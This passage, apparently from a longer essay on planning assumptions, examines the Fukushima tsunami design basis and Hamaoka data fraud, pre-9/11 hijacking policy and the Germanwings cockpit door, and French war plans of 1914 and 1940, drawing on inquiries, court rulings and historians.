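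### The assumption that power would soon return

The plant also depended on the assumption that power would be restored quickly after an outage. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guidelines that NISA applied, required plants to withstand only a short loss of all alternating-current power. Under its 1990 design guide, reviewers did not need to consider a long loss, because operators could expect to repair the power lines or the emergency supply. This was reasonable for an ordinary breakdown on a reliable grid.

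The plant's batteries were designed to last about eight hours, but outside power did not return to Units 1 and 2 until 20 March, nine days after the tsunami. In the meantime, workers took batteries from cars so they could read their instruments. Acton and Hibbs argue that emergency measures for a blackout must be prepared in advance, well practised and possible with local resources alone, and that the measures at Fukushima met none of these conditions.

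Someone who questioned this assumption could have improved the plant without knowing anything about tsunamis, because portable generators on high ground would also help after a fire or a storm. But preparing for a long blackout would not have been enough if planners had still expected the rest of the plant to stay dry. Without the seawater pumps, the operators also needed another way to remove heat, and any new power supply needed working switchgear.

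### Where the inquiries disagree

The investigators agree that TEPCO and the regulator prepared badly for tsunamis. They disagree about the causes and about how confidently anyone can say that the accident was preventable.

In July 2012, the Japanese parliament's commission, known as NAIIC, called the accident man-made and put much of the blame on the regulator's closeness to the industry. It also suspected that the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the water arrived. If so, designing the plant for the correct wave height might not have saved that reactor. The IAEA rejects the suspicion of earthquake damage because it found no sign of a large pipe break and the generators failed immediately after the seawater pumps did. The IAEA had three more years of data, and its explanation fits the timing better.

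The government's investigators focused more on how TEPCO worked. In their final report, which Okuyama quotes, they described a "vertically-segmented" workforce whose members lacked an overview of the emergency. They had also criticised operators in their interim report for delays in cooling Units 1 and 3. Acton and Hibbs think it unfair to put much blame on the operators. At Unit 1 it took almost three hours to restore some instruments, and by then fuel damage was imminent.

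The IAEA compared Japanese practice with its own safety standards and declined to judge anyone's responsibility. It found that no Japanese rule required operators to reassess a site's hazards as knowledge improved. In 2006, however, regulators asked for a review of earthquake safety that was also supposed to cover tsunamis. By late 2010 NISA had received reports for three of the plant's units, but they left out tsunamis, which TEPCO planned to evaluate by 2016.

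Acton and Hibbs call the accident preventable, but they write only that better practice "might" have revealed the danger, because warnings are easier to spot with hindsight. Synolakis and Kânoğlu are much more critical. They argue that the design earthquake should have had a magnitude of at least 8.2, and that experienced engineers would never have accepted different design earthquakes for plants so close together. They also criticise a TEPCO study presented in November 2010, which still put the tsunami height at 5.7 metres and used a computer grid too coarse to show the plant's breakwater properly. Their technical criticisms are convincing, but the 2008 trial run used a magnitude of 8.2 and still underestimated the wave in front of the reactors.

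The agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investigators relied heavily on the same TEPCO calculations. The reports also have gaps in common. Okuyama writes that none of the early accident reports gives the details of how managers overruled the specialists, and that the public learned them only from court proceedings between 2017 and 2019.

### Plants that stayed safe

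The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, was closer to the source of the tsunami and met a wave of about 13 metres. Its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had begun with almost the same information as Fukushima Daiichi's owner. A committee of its engineers interviewed local people in 1968 and concluded that the highest likely tsunami was about 3 metres. But the engineers also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose heights at the site they did not know, and set the ground at 14.8 metres.

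That decision mattered more than any later calculation. In 2002 Tohoku used the same civil engineers' method as TEPCO and estimated a tsunami height of 13.6 metres. The method depended on local history, and it worked well for Onagawa because the nearby coast has records of very large tsunamis. Luck also helped. The ground sank by a metre in the earthquake, which left less than a metre to spare, and water still entered a reactor building's basement through a pump conduit. Only one of the five outside power lines survived.

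After the local prefecture published a tsunami scenario in 2007, the operator of Tokai Daini, a plant about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, decided to build a wall around its seawater pumps and seal the pump pits. Workers finished the wall two days before the 2011 tsunami. They had sealed the pipe openings in one pit but not in the other, and Acton and Hibbs report that water entered only the unsealed one. The plant lost one generator and kept two. This shows how much a modest measure can do, but the wave there was only about 5.4 metres high, so the same seals might not have held at Fukushima Daiichi.

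An earlier warning came in December 1999, when a storm surge flooded two reactors at the Blayais plant near Bordeaux, France. Operators shut them down safely. According to Acton and Hibbs, European countries then greatly strengthened their plants against extreme natural events, and Japanese operators knew about it. Blayais is one of several plants where a flood or an earthquake exceeded the design basis without causing a meltdown. Acton and Hibbs conclude that safety margins are probably enough for most such events. A wrong design basis is therefore dangerous mainly when the margin is thin and one event can disable all the backups.

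### What the courts decided

In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for the accident (The Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026). The majority reasoned that if TEPCO had been ordered to act, it would probably have built a sea wall to stop the predicted tsunami, but that the actual tsunami was larger and came from a different direction.

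Lower courts have followed this ruling. Zhang (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, a Xinhua report, describes a case that 221 evacuees brought in Osaka. On 2 September 2026 the court there rejected their claim against the state, holding that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident. It ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about 90 million yen in total, of the 2.9 billion the group had sought. The plaintiffs plan to appeal.

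Courts have ruled both for and against TEPCO's executives. In July 2022, in a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned this ruling in June 2025, finding that they did not have enough reason to foresee such a tsunami. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive on charges of criminal negligence.

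None of this means that the design basis was sound. A criminal court asks what particular people could foresee, and requires a high standard of proof. The ruling on the state depended heavily on which precaution the judges had in mind. A sea wall built for the 2008 prediction might well have failed, but the protection offered by sealed rooms and generators on higher ground would not have depended on the wave's direction.

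### New rules and falsified data at Hamaoka

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012. Operators must now upgrade existing plants when standards change, and since 2013 they have had to prepare for a long loss of power. Each reactor must pass a new safety review before it can restart. By September 2026 fifteen had done so, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

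Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands where seismologists expect a huge earthquake, and it closed in 2011 at the government's request. In 2012, Acton and Hibbs praised Chubu for strengthening the plant against earthquakes when no rule required it. An outside committee has since concluded that the company had begun to falsify its earthquake data by about 2012 at the latest.

Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes how Chubu employees picked the earthquake wave they wanted and then selected nineteen others to make it look average. Chubu had told the regulator that it simulated twenty waves and chose the one closest to the average as representative. Suppose honest simulations range from 80 to 120 on some scale of shaking, with an average of 100. An engineer who wants 90 can choose that run first and then add nineteen more that also average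 about 90, and a reviewer who sees only these twenty will find nothing odd.

The committee found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The records for the other 17 were too incomplete to judge. Staff had raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them. The regulator suspended its review only in December 2025, after investigating a whistleblower's tip, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026). The committee did not link the president or chairman directly to the manipulation, but it found top managers had pressed for an early restart and harshly reprimanded the team handling the application.

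Both men resigned, and Chubu decided to withdraw its applications, though it intends to apply again. In November it announced disciplinary action against seven former executives (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). On 1 December Japanese media, citing unnamed sources, reported that the regulator's staff had put the violation in the most serious of four categories. Zhang (2026), in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, adds that officials expect to penalise the company before the end of the year.

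The reformed system kept the reactors shut during the review, so they never ran on the basis of the false figures. It was much worse at finding the fraud, which continued through more than ten years of review. Chubu's employees acted knowingly, so this failure differed from the one at Fukushima, where managers waited for more research. Strict rules may even have made fraud more tempting, since a restart now depended on the design earthquake. One whistleblower's tip does not show whether other operators have done the same. Reviewers would have a better chance of finding out if they asked for every simulation a company ran, including those it discarded.

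## The 9/11 Commission and the hijacker who was expected to bargain

Before September 2001, American airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers. The training suited a hijacker who wanted something, such as asylum or the release of prisoners, and who had to stay alive to get it. On 11 September 2001, nineteen men hijacked four airliners, apparently with small knives. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field. Nearly 3,000 people died.

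The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president created in 2002, reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed over 1,200 people. Its 2004 final report describes a security system with several separate defences, which all failed on the same morning, largely for the same reason.

### The Common Strategy

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called its procedure for hijackings the Common Strategy. One of the officials most involved said that the agency had developed it with the airlines and the FBI in the early 1980s, based on past hijackings. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights*, a staff statement of January 2004, those cases showed that the longer a hijacking went on, the more likely it was to end peacefully. The FAA therefore wanted crews to use delaying tactics, accommodate the hijackers if necessary, and land as soon as possible.

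The written outline of the strategy advised crews not to negotiate with hijackers or try to overpower them, so Jane Garvey, who ran the FAA from 1997 to 2002, was not quite right when she later described it as negotiation. Crews were supposed to communicate with the authorities, and the police or the military would deal with the hijackers once the plane was on the ground. Crews also learned to discourage passengers from heroics. The FAA's training material had no guidance on what to do if hijackers became violent.

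The record was accurate, but it supported a narrower conclusion than officials drew. Hijackings tend to last a long time when the hijackers want something that takes time to get. Someone who means to crash the plane has no reason to wait, so long hijackings would end better than short ones even if delay achieved nothing. Cases in which hijackers bargained also could not show how delay would affect those with no demands.

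### What each layer needed to be true

The FAA relied on layers of security so that one measure would catch what another missed. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, another staff statement, lists seven layers, four of which mattered for this attack: intelligence, passenger prescreening, checkpoint screening and onboard security.

FAA intelligence analysts looked for specific and credible evidence of plots against aviation. They put people on the no-fly list only if other agencies had linked them to such a threat. As a result, the list had 12 names in September 2001, while a State Department watchlist had about 60,000, including two of the hijackers. The short list made sense only if terrorists with no known interest in aircraft would not attack them. The attack the FAA worried about most was a bombing by someone who did not intend to die.

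That worry also shaped prescreening. A computer program picked out passengers who might be a risk, and the airline then either checked their hold luggage for explosives or kept it off the plane until they had boarded. Holding back a bag stops a bomber who plans to be elsewhere when it explodes, but not a passenger who is willing to die on board. The program or an airline agent picked out ten of the nineteen hijackers, and all ten boarded. Until the late 1990s, the FAA had also required airlines to search selected passengers' hand luggage. It dropped this requirement partly because officials thought the checkpoints were working.

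Checkpoint metal detectors were set to detect at least as much metal as a .22-calibre handgun contains. Passengers could carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, which the FAA did not consider menacing. Officials had rejected a ban in 1993 because small blades were hard to detect and more false alarms would have lengthened the queues. At Washington's Dulles airport, two hijackers set off two detectors each, and screeners let them through after checking them with a hand-held detector. The 9/11 Commission staff believed that some hijackers were carrying knives the rules allowed. If so, a more careful screener would have found the knives but let the hijackers keep them.

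A small knife may be enough to hijack a plane if the crew is trained to comply, but it is a poor weapon against a plane full of people who intend to resist. Compliance is safe only if the hijackers want to land. Although the rule on knives looked like a technical matter of blade lengths, it therefore relied as much as the Common Strategy did on an assumption about the hijackers' aims.

Aircraft had few other defenses on board. The government's 33 air marshals did not guard domestic flights. Airlines had to keep cockpit doors locked, but the doors were easy to force and keys were widely available. Stronger doors would hardly have helped under the Common Strategy, which told crews to cooperate with hijackers. In early 2001, the security chairman of the pilots' union said a pilot would open even a vault-like door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

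The military's plan had the same weakness. It assumed that the pilot would report the hijacking, that officials would have time to pass a request up to the defence secretary's office, and that fighters would then follow five miles behind the airliner to watch it. On 9/11 the hijackers of three of the four planes turned off the transponders, which identify aircraft to controllers. The regional air defence centre learned of the first hijacking nine minutes before that plane crashed, and the 9/11 Commission found that it had less warning of the other three.

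Layers like these do not back each other up, as a hypothetical example shows. If each of four layers independently stops 70% of hijackers who hope to bargain, fewer than 1% will get past all four. If each layer stops only 10% of hijackers who carry permitted knives and are willing to die, about 66% of them will get through. When one hijacker in a hundred is suicidal, the system still stops more than 98% of all attempts, so it can have an excellent record while stopping only about a third of the most dangerous ones.

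Unlike the tsunami at Fukushima, the hijackers could look for this weakness. Al-Qaeda's members took test flights and watched how airport security worked. The Commission's staff think the plotters designed a plan that would succeed however good the screeners were, and all nineteen hijackers got through security.

### Suicide hijacking as a known possibility

The FAA's security office had considered suicide hijackings in the United States by March 1998. In August 1999 its intelligence analysts listed a suicide hijacking among several ways Osama bin Laden might use a hijacked plane, but judged it unlikely because it "does not offer an opportunity for dialogue" about freeing Omar Abdel Rahman, an imprisoned cleric, and other captives. This argument was close to circular, since the analysts assumed that bin Laden would hijack a plane in order to bargain and then discounted suicide because it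 was no use for bargaining.

In 2000 and early 2001 the FAA told airlines and airports that "fortunately" it had no indication that any group was thinking of a suicide hijacking. At the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004), commissioner Timothy Roemer read out another passage from an FAA document of the same period. In it, the FAA noted that a domestic flight would probably suit hijackers better if they wanted to die in a spectacular explosion rather than exchange hostages. The FAA kept assuming that hijackers would bargain even though it had written down the main reason this might be wrong.

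Officials also had the case of Air France Flight 8969, which Algerian Islamists seized at Algiers on 24 December 1994. French commandos stormed the plane at Marseille two days later and killed the four hijackers. The 9/11 Commission thought the hijackers most likely intended to blow it up over Paris, and possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Cathal Flynn, then the FAA's head of security, asked a French police official how the hijackers could have made a pilot do that. The official also told him there were signs that the hijackers and passengers had begun to bond at Marseille, which did not suggest a plan to kill everyone. The case could be seen as a success for the Common Strategy, since the plane had landed and the delay had given the commandos time to prepare.

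Flynn's question assumed that the airline's own pilot would be flying, though he does not seem to have noticed the assumption. If that were so, the question was sensible, because a pilot with a knife at his throat could still choose to bring the plane down in a field or a river. Edmond Soliday, United Airlines' former head of safety, testified that nobody he knew had considered hijackers who could fly and navigate a complex airliner themselves.

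An analyst who had worked through the attack from the hijackers' side might have found this assumption. The 9/11 Commission argues that such an exercise would soon have shown that the attackers lacked a suicidal member who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have become a warning sign, or what Dewar calls a signpost. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix reported that possible extremists were attending flight schools, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school in Minnesota had aroused suspicion. The FAA knew of the arrest before the attacks but did not see the Phoenix memo until well afterwards. Flynn told the Commission that he regretted not having gathered more people to ask how terrorists would carry out an attack.

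### The case for the old strategy

Soliday also told the 9/11 Commission that the Common Strategy had saved many lives, and that reacting violently to earlier hijackers would have led to many deaths. He recalled a RAND expert testifying at a government hearing in the late 1990s that "these people are not suicidal". Past plots also suggested a threat from bombs. Smuggled explosives had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, and the plot that Manila police broke up in 1995 was mainly a plan to bomb airliners, although one of the plotters said they had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. The 1997 report of a presidential commission on aviation security did not mention suicide hijackings.

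Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, testified that there were at least tens of thousands of reports of terrorist threats. Anyone who picks out the few about aircraft today already knows which ones mattered. The FBI investigated and dismissed two of the most striking reports from 1998, about crashing planes into the World Trade Center and into an American airport.

Officials were also reassured because nobody had hijacked or bombed a US-flagged aircraft for over a decade. This was weak evidence of good security, since attacks may also stop because few people are attempting them, and government inspectors had been documenting serious failures at the checkpoints for twenty years.

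The defence works well for the Common Strategy as a general rule, because telling crews in 1995 to fight every hijacker would probably have got people killed. It is a much weaker excuse for having no alternative. Once its analysts had written down the suicide scenario, the FAA could have kept the strategy and added separate instructions for hijackers who attacked the crew or tried to take the controls. Those instructions might have required pilots to keep the cockpit door shut while hijackers murdered a colleague behind it. Crews might also have recognised the danger too late, because the hijackings of 9/11 began much like ordinary ones. On three of the planes, the hijackers announced that they had a bomb, were returning to the airport, or had taken over.

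### Flight 93

United Airlines Flight 93 left Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late. By 9:03 two other planes had hit the World Trade Center, but the 9/11 Commission found that leaders at the FAA and the airlines do not seem to have thought to warn aircraft still in the air. Ed Ballinger, a United dispatcher, began sending warnings on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached Flight 93 at about 9:24, and two minutes later the captain, Jason Dahl, asked him to confirm it. The hijackers attacked at 9:28.

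The hijackers claimed to have a bomb and told everyone to stay seated. Passengers and crew telephoned people on the ground, and in at least five of the calls they shared news of the attacks in New York. One caller said they had voted on whether to rush the hijackers. At 9:57, 29 minutes after the takeover, the passengers attacked the cockpit. The hijacker at the controls rolled and pitched the plane to try to knock them off their feet. About six minutes after the attack began, the plane crashed, some 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

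Within half an hour, these passengers had abandoned an expectation that the FAA had held for about twenty years. News of the earlier crashes clearly mattered, but so did having time to act. On United Flight 175, one passenger guessed at 9:00 that the hijackers meant to fly into a building, and another had just told his mother that passengers were thinking of storming the cockpit. The plane hit the South Tower at 9:03. On American Flight 77, at least one passenger learned of the earlier crashes, at most about twenty minutes before the plane hit the Pentagon. Flight 93's passengers had longer to share what they knew, and they faced four hijackers instead of the five on each of the other flights.

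The hijackers had already taken the cockpit of United 93 by the time the passengers realised that this was a suicide attack. The passengers prevented the plane from hitting the Capitol or the White House, but they died when it crashed. Crews would have needed a cockpit door that could withstand forced entry and instructions not to open it in order to keep hijackers away from the controls.

### The locked door and Germanwings

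The FAA had considered stronger cockpit doors before 2001. Garvey testified that the main objection was decompression, since a sudden loss of pressure on one side of a sealed door can damage the aircraft. Slade Gorton, a commissioner, suspected that the real reason was the policy of cooperating with hijackers, and Garvey agreed that this was part of it. After the attacks, the FAA required reinforced doors, and regulators elsewhere did the same.

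A locked door protects the passengers if the attacker is outside the cockpit and the people inside can be trusted. Some evidence already cast doubt on this assumption. In 1999 EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed off Massachusetts. According to the 9/11 Commission, the most plausible explanation is that a pilot deliberately flew it into the sea, although Egyptian officials blamed a mechanical fault. In 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board.

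On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit for a few minutes. His co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. Crew members could open such doors with an emergency code if the pilots were unconscious, but the designers had let anyone in the cockpit override the code, because hijackers might force a flight attendant to reveal it. The door worked as its designers intended, which made the descent harder to stop. The captain tried to break the door down, but about ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

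Within days the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, as US airlines already did. A flight attendant would enter whenever a pilot left. In 2016 the agency let airlines decide after assessing the risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the practice. They argued that it did not make flying safer and created new risks, because the door stayed open longer and more people had access to the cockpit.

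Their argument has some force. A flight attendant could let a locked-out captain back in but might not be able to overpower a determined pilot. The captain of EgyptAir 990 returned to the cockpit and still could not save the plane. The practice requires airlines to trust all their cabin crew as well as their pilots. But a pilot may be less likely to try to crash the plane with somebody watching. There are too few cases to tell which effect is larger.

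The door is harder to improve, because any method that reliably lets a captain back in could also help a hijacker who threatens the captain. European regulators therefore focused on the pilots. Rules adopted in 2018 require airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness before they start flying for the airline and to give them access to a support programme. These measures still depend on pilots being willing to admit that they are ill, and Lubitz had hidden his illness from his employer.

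## What the archives show about the war plans of 1914 and 1940

General staffs write detailed plans and keep them secret, so historians have a lot to study once the files open. Minutes of closed meetings record what officers told each other before they knew how the war would go. But files get lost, generals write memoirs to defend themselves, and scholars who read the same papers decades later still disagree about them.

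Germany's plan for 1914 is hard to establish from the archives, since much of the Prussian army's archive burned in an air raid in 1945. Alfred von Schlieffen, who headed the German general staff until 1906, left a memorandum on sending most of the army through Belgium and around the French fortifications to defeat France quickly. In 1999 the historian Terence Zuber argued that the memorandum had never been a real war plan. Terence Holmes, the first to reply, held that it was a genuine plan to beat France with the forces available, though troop numbers remained a concern. Part of *War Planning, Mobilization and the War of Movement in 1914* covers the long and sometimes personal debate that followed Zuber's argument.

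### The belief that attackers would win

Before 1914 many European officers believed that the attacker would win quickly. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argued that this belief spread from armies to politicians and the public just as rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence stronger. Joseph Joffre, who took command of the French army in 1911, declared that the army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". French and British officers claimed that attacking raised morale and that high morale could overcome superior firepower.

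Ferdinand Foch, a French military theorist who later commanded the Allied armies, thought he could prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times as fast, they fire 10,000 more.

Foch's sums are correct, but they leave out that attackers have to cross open ground while defenders can lie in a trench. Suppose one bullet in a hundred hits a man in the open, one in a thousand hits a man in a trench, and the crossing takes ten minutes. If each man fires one shot a minute, the attackers lose about 100 men. At ten shots a minute, they lose about 900, nearly half their force, while the defenders lose about 150.

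Van Evera thinks the belief in attack helped cause the war. If conquest is easy, a country gains a lot by mobilising or striking first and takes a serious risk by waiting. However, much of his evidence is what officers and politicians said to an audience, and they did not always say what they thought. Kiesling (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, describes how Joffre pressed for years for howitzers to match Germany's, but the artillery branch cut an order of 220 to 36. In January 1914 he still gave the army's senior council a positive report on its artillery, which he later defended as necessary for morale. Joffre's memoirs are self-interested, but some of the confident talk about attacking was probably also meant to raise morale.

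### What observers reported from Manchuria

Officers had recent evidence about modern firepower. Many countries sent observers to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 in Manchuria. The two armies rarely let them watch fighting, but they saw the battlefields afterwards and studied the documents that both sides issued. According to *Pre-war Military Planning (France)* (Cosson, 2014), the observers described enormous battlefields full of trenches, where soldiers were invisible, and battles that continued day and night for a week with heavy losses and no clear result. They analysed the effect of machine guns in detail and worried about ammunition running out.

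Cosson thinks that nobody could dismiss these reports, and that they made French officers doubt whether a future war could be short and mobile. But the reports could also support the opposite conclusion. Russian defenders killed waves of Japanese infantry in the barbed wire at Port Arthur, but Japan took the fortress and won the war. An officer who already believed in attacking could conclude that attacks worked if a country was willing to accept the losses.

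French doctrine became more aggressive after the war in Manchuria. Cosson argues that officers found the prospect of anonymous, indecisive trench warfare so repellent that they put their faith in a violent rush to get the army past it. If he is right, they had noticed the evidence against their scenario and adopted the doctrine partly in response.

### Why the French army chose attack

Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive*, attributes the French army's doctrine of attack to the army's own interests. The Dreyfus affair, in which the army wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason and covered up its mistake, had turned many republican politicians against its leaders. Reformers wanted shorter military service and more reliance on reservists. Professional officers believed reservists could hold a position but not attack, so a doctrine of attack gave them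 an argument for keeping a large standing army. For Germany, Snyder puts more weight on the general staff's freedom to plan with little civilian control.

Cosson also stresses short service, but for different reasons. A 1905 law cut service to two years and made it universal, which left officers with less time to train a more varied group of recruits. Newer training methods relied on soldiers' initiative, and many officers found them complicated and a threat to their authority, while teaching men to rush forward with the bayonet was simpler.

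Snyder argues that officers used the doctrine to resist short service, while Cosson argues that they used it to cope with it. Both may be right about different officers. The two motives are hard to tell apart in the files, because an officer who wanted to protect the professional army would also have written about the difficulty of training recruits.

Douglas Porch's *The March To The Marne*, reviewed by Bond (1982), rejects the older view that the professional army caused the huge losses of 1914 and 1915 by forcing its doctrine on politicians who preferred defence.

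### Plan XVII and the open frontier

The doctrine is a better explanation of how French soldiers fought than of where Joffre sent them. Kiesling and Cosson both describe his Plan XVII as mainly a plan for assembling the army, though it has a reputation as a blind charge into Lorraine, the border region that France had partly lost to Germany in 1871. In their accounts, the plan left Joffre to choose the direction of attack once he knew what the Germans were doing. He thought they would probably enter Belgium, and he intended to feint in Alsace and Lorraine and mainly attack further north, against the flank of their advance.

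Joffre's plan was sound only if the Germans stayed east of the river Meuse, because he left most of the Belgian frontier open. To go further west, they would need more men than their active army could supply, so they would have to put reservists in the front line. In April 1914, French intelligence obtained German documents describing this use of reservists. According to Kiesling, Joffre's memoirs do not make clear whether he thought the Germans could not make the wider advance or could make it only by leaving their centre fatally weak.

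In 1911 Joffre's predecessor, Victor Michel, had proposed a plan for the wider advance. He wanted to spread the army along the Belgian frontier and find the extra men by combining reserve regiments with active ones. The senior council rejected this unanimously. One general called Michel a "looney" and said "there is nothing to consider". Somebody leaked the minutes to the press, and the war minister removed Michel from his post. Joffre later listed serious technical problems with mixing the regiments, but Kiesling found that the council members had offered objections rather than reasoned argument.

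Kiesling doesn't think better intelligence would have solved the problem. She argues that Joffre could consider only the German moves he had the means to answer, and that an offensive plan let him concentrate on his own intentions. Her argument is plausible, and it resembles what happened at TEPCO's headquarters in 2008, where one manager thought defences against a 15.7-metre tsunami unrealistic. But it is hard to test because, as Kiesling herself says, commanders do not admit to such reasoning, so it does not appear in the historical record.

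Joffre also had sensible reasons to attack. If the French stayed on the defensive, Germany could defeat Russia first and then turn on France alone, and Russia was unlikely to attack by itself. In 1912 he asked permission to enter Belgium before the Germans did, but the government refused for fear of losing British support. He could then either attack over the difficult ground of Lorraine or wait for the Germans to move.

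Joffre's secrecy made errors harder to catch. On 31 July 1914 Charles Lanrezac, who commanded the army on the exposed left, wrote to warn him what would happen if the Germans crossed the Meuse. Lanrezac got no reply and concluded that Joffre must have prepared a better plan that was too secret to share, but no such plan existed.

The Germans did put reservists in the front line, which let them go west of the Meuse while keeping a strong centre. The French attacks failed, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone. Joffre turned his retreating army around and stopped the Germans at the Marne in September, as 1914-1918-online's *Joffre, Joseph Jacques Cesaire* recounts. The railways and the freedom of decision that Plan XVII gave him remained useful after its main assumption proved wrong. He later blamed the August defeats on soldiers and commanders who had not mastered the new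 doctrine, which spared him from questioning the doctrine.

### Whether planners really expected a short war

By the end of 1914, France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary had together lost just under 4.5 million men (Terraine 1994, *General Joffre*). In the traditional account, this shocked leaders who had expected to win within months. Lieber's *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007) disputes this for Germany. It argues from newly available documents that German leaders went to war to dominate Europe, understood modern warfare, and knew the fighting would almost certainly be long and bloody. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* also uses recently discovered papers to argue that German leaders consciously risked war, and that some soldiers wanted it soon because they thought Germany's chances were getting worse.

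Other historians explain how commanders could expect a long war but plan for a short one. Kiesling reports Holger Herwig's view that the German command hoped winning the opening battle would put it in a better position for a long war or for negotiations. She suggests that intelligent men could expect a short war and a long one at the same time. The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) argues more simply that Germany had to fight a short war because its economy could not support a long one.

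The planners' purchases are a useful check on their statements. Germany had no large reserves of food or raw materials for a long blockade, and its government set up an office to manage raw materials only after the war had begun. Both the French and the German armies ran short of shells within months. Even if Lieber is right about what German leaders expected, they had prepared for a short war. Dewar and colleagues would call the short war a suppressed assumption, one that planners have noticed but leave unstated. A planner who reads the private doubts in such a file might wrongly think the organisation had allowed for them by ordering more shells.

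Lieber's argument weakens Van Evera's explanation of why the war began more than it weakens explanations of the French losses, because his evidence is about German leaders. Snyder replied in 2008 in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*, and the dispute continues.

### What the Maginot Line was for

After 1918 the French army drew the opposite lesson about firepower. Its leaders had seen machine guns kill attacking soldiers, and they expected the next war to be long. From about 1930 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of underground forts and gun positions named after the war minister André Maginot. The main section covered the German border and ended near Luxembourg, well short of the sea.

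The forts were meant to hold off a surprise attack during the two to three weeks France needed to mobilise its reservists, and to protect the mines and factories of Lorraine. They would also save manpower. France had about 40 million people and Germany well over 60 million, and the number of young Frenchmen reaching military age would fall by about half in the late 1930s because so few children were born during the First World War. Finally, strong defences in Lorraine would push a German attack north into Belgium, where the French could fight with Belgian and British help and keep the destruction off their own soil.

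France left the gap in the north deliberately. Continuing the forts along the Belgian border would have been expensive, much of the ground there was wet or built up, and the Belgians would have taken the forts as a sign that France meant to abandon them.

### The assumptions north of the line

By 1940 the wider French plan depended heavily on an advance into Belgium as well as on fortifications. Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, expected the main German attack in central Belgium and planned to rush his best mobile troops forward to meet it. Belgium had returned to neutrality in 1936, so French troops could not enter until the Germans invaded. In spring 1940 Gamelin extended the planned advance towards the Netherlands, using an army from his central reserve.

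It was reasonable for the Allies to expect the main German attack in central Belgium, because that was the German plan until February 1940. In January a German aircraft came down in Belgium with an officer carrying parts of that plan, which gave the Allies good evidence for the scenario they already favoured. The Germans then moved their main effort south to the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills between the Maginot Line and the Belgian plain.

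French commanders had put some of their weakest divisions behind the Ardennes because they thought the terrain would slow an attacker. Philippe Pétain, then war minister, had called the forests "impenetrable" in 1934, provided the army prepared special defences there. Few French officers believed the forests were impassable, but they expected the Germans to need a week or more to reach the Meuse in strength and bring up heavy artillery for a crossing, and French reserves to arrive first.

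Reserves that need six days to arrive will be in time for an attack that takes nine days, but three days late for one that takes three. The Germans invaded on 10 May 1940 and crossed the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May, using bombers instead of waiting for their artillery. In a 1938 map exercise, a French general had found that they could advance at about that speed.

The army's method of command also depended on having time. French doctrine called for a methodical battle, in which senior officers coordinated infantry, tanks and artillery step by step on a timetable. At Sedan, a counterattack that might have struck the Germans on the evening of 13 May didn't begin until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing the river. On 20 May the Germans reached the Channel and cut off the armies in Belgium.

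In 1914 Joffre could correct his mistake because he still had troops available and weeks to move them. In 1940 Gamelin had already sent his reserve north. By Churchill's account, when he asked Gamelin on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, Gamelin told him there was none.

### Whether the line itself failed

The Maginot Line did most of what its builders wanted, although people often use its name to mean a useless defence that the enemy walks around. The French mobilised behind the forts undisturbed, and the Germans attacked further north. When the Germans did assault the line, they captured some smaller works and broke through between the forts in June, after most of the supporting troops had left. None of the large forts on the German border fell to an assault, and most of their crews surrendered only after the armistice.

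The strongest criticism of the Maginot Line concerns manpower. In May 1940 the French kept more than thirty divisions behind it and along the Rhine, facing nineteen German ones. The forts were supposed to free soldiers for the north, and Gamelin could have used them that way, but he chose not to.

Spending the Maginot Line's budget on tanks, as some critics propose, probably would not have changed the result if France had used them in the same way. France already had more tanks than Germany on this front, and many of them had better guns and armour. Stronger fortifications at Sedan might have changed the result, since the bunkers there were unfinished. In that limited sense the line was too short, but the French had left the sector weak because of their beliefs about the Ardennes.

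### Doctrine, politics or intelligence

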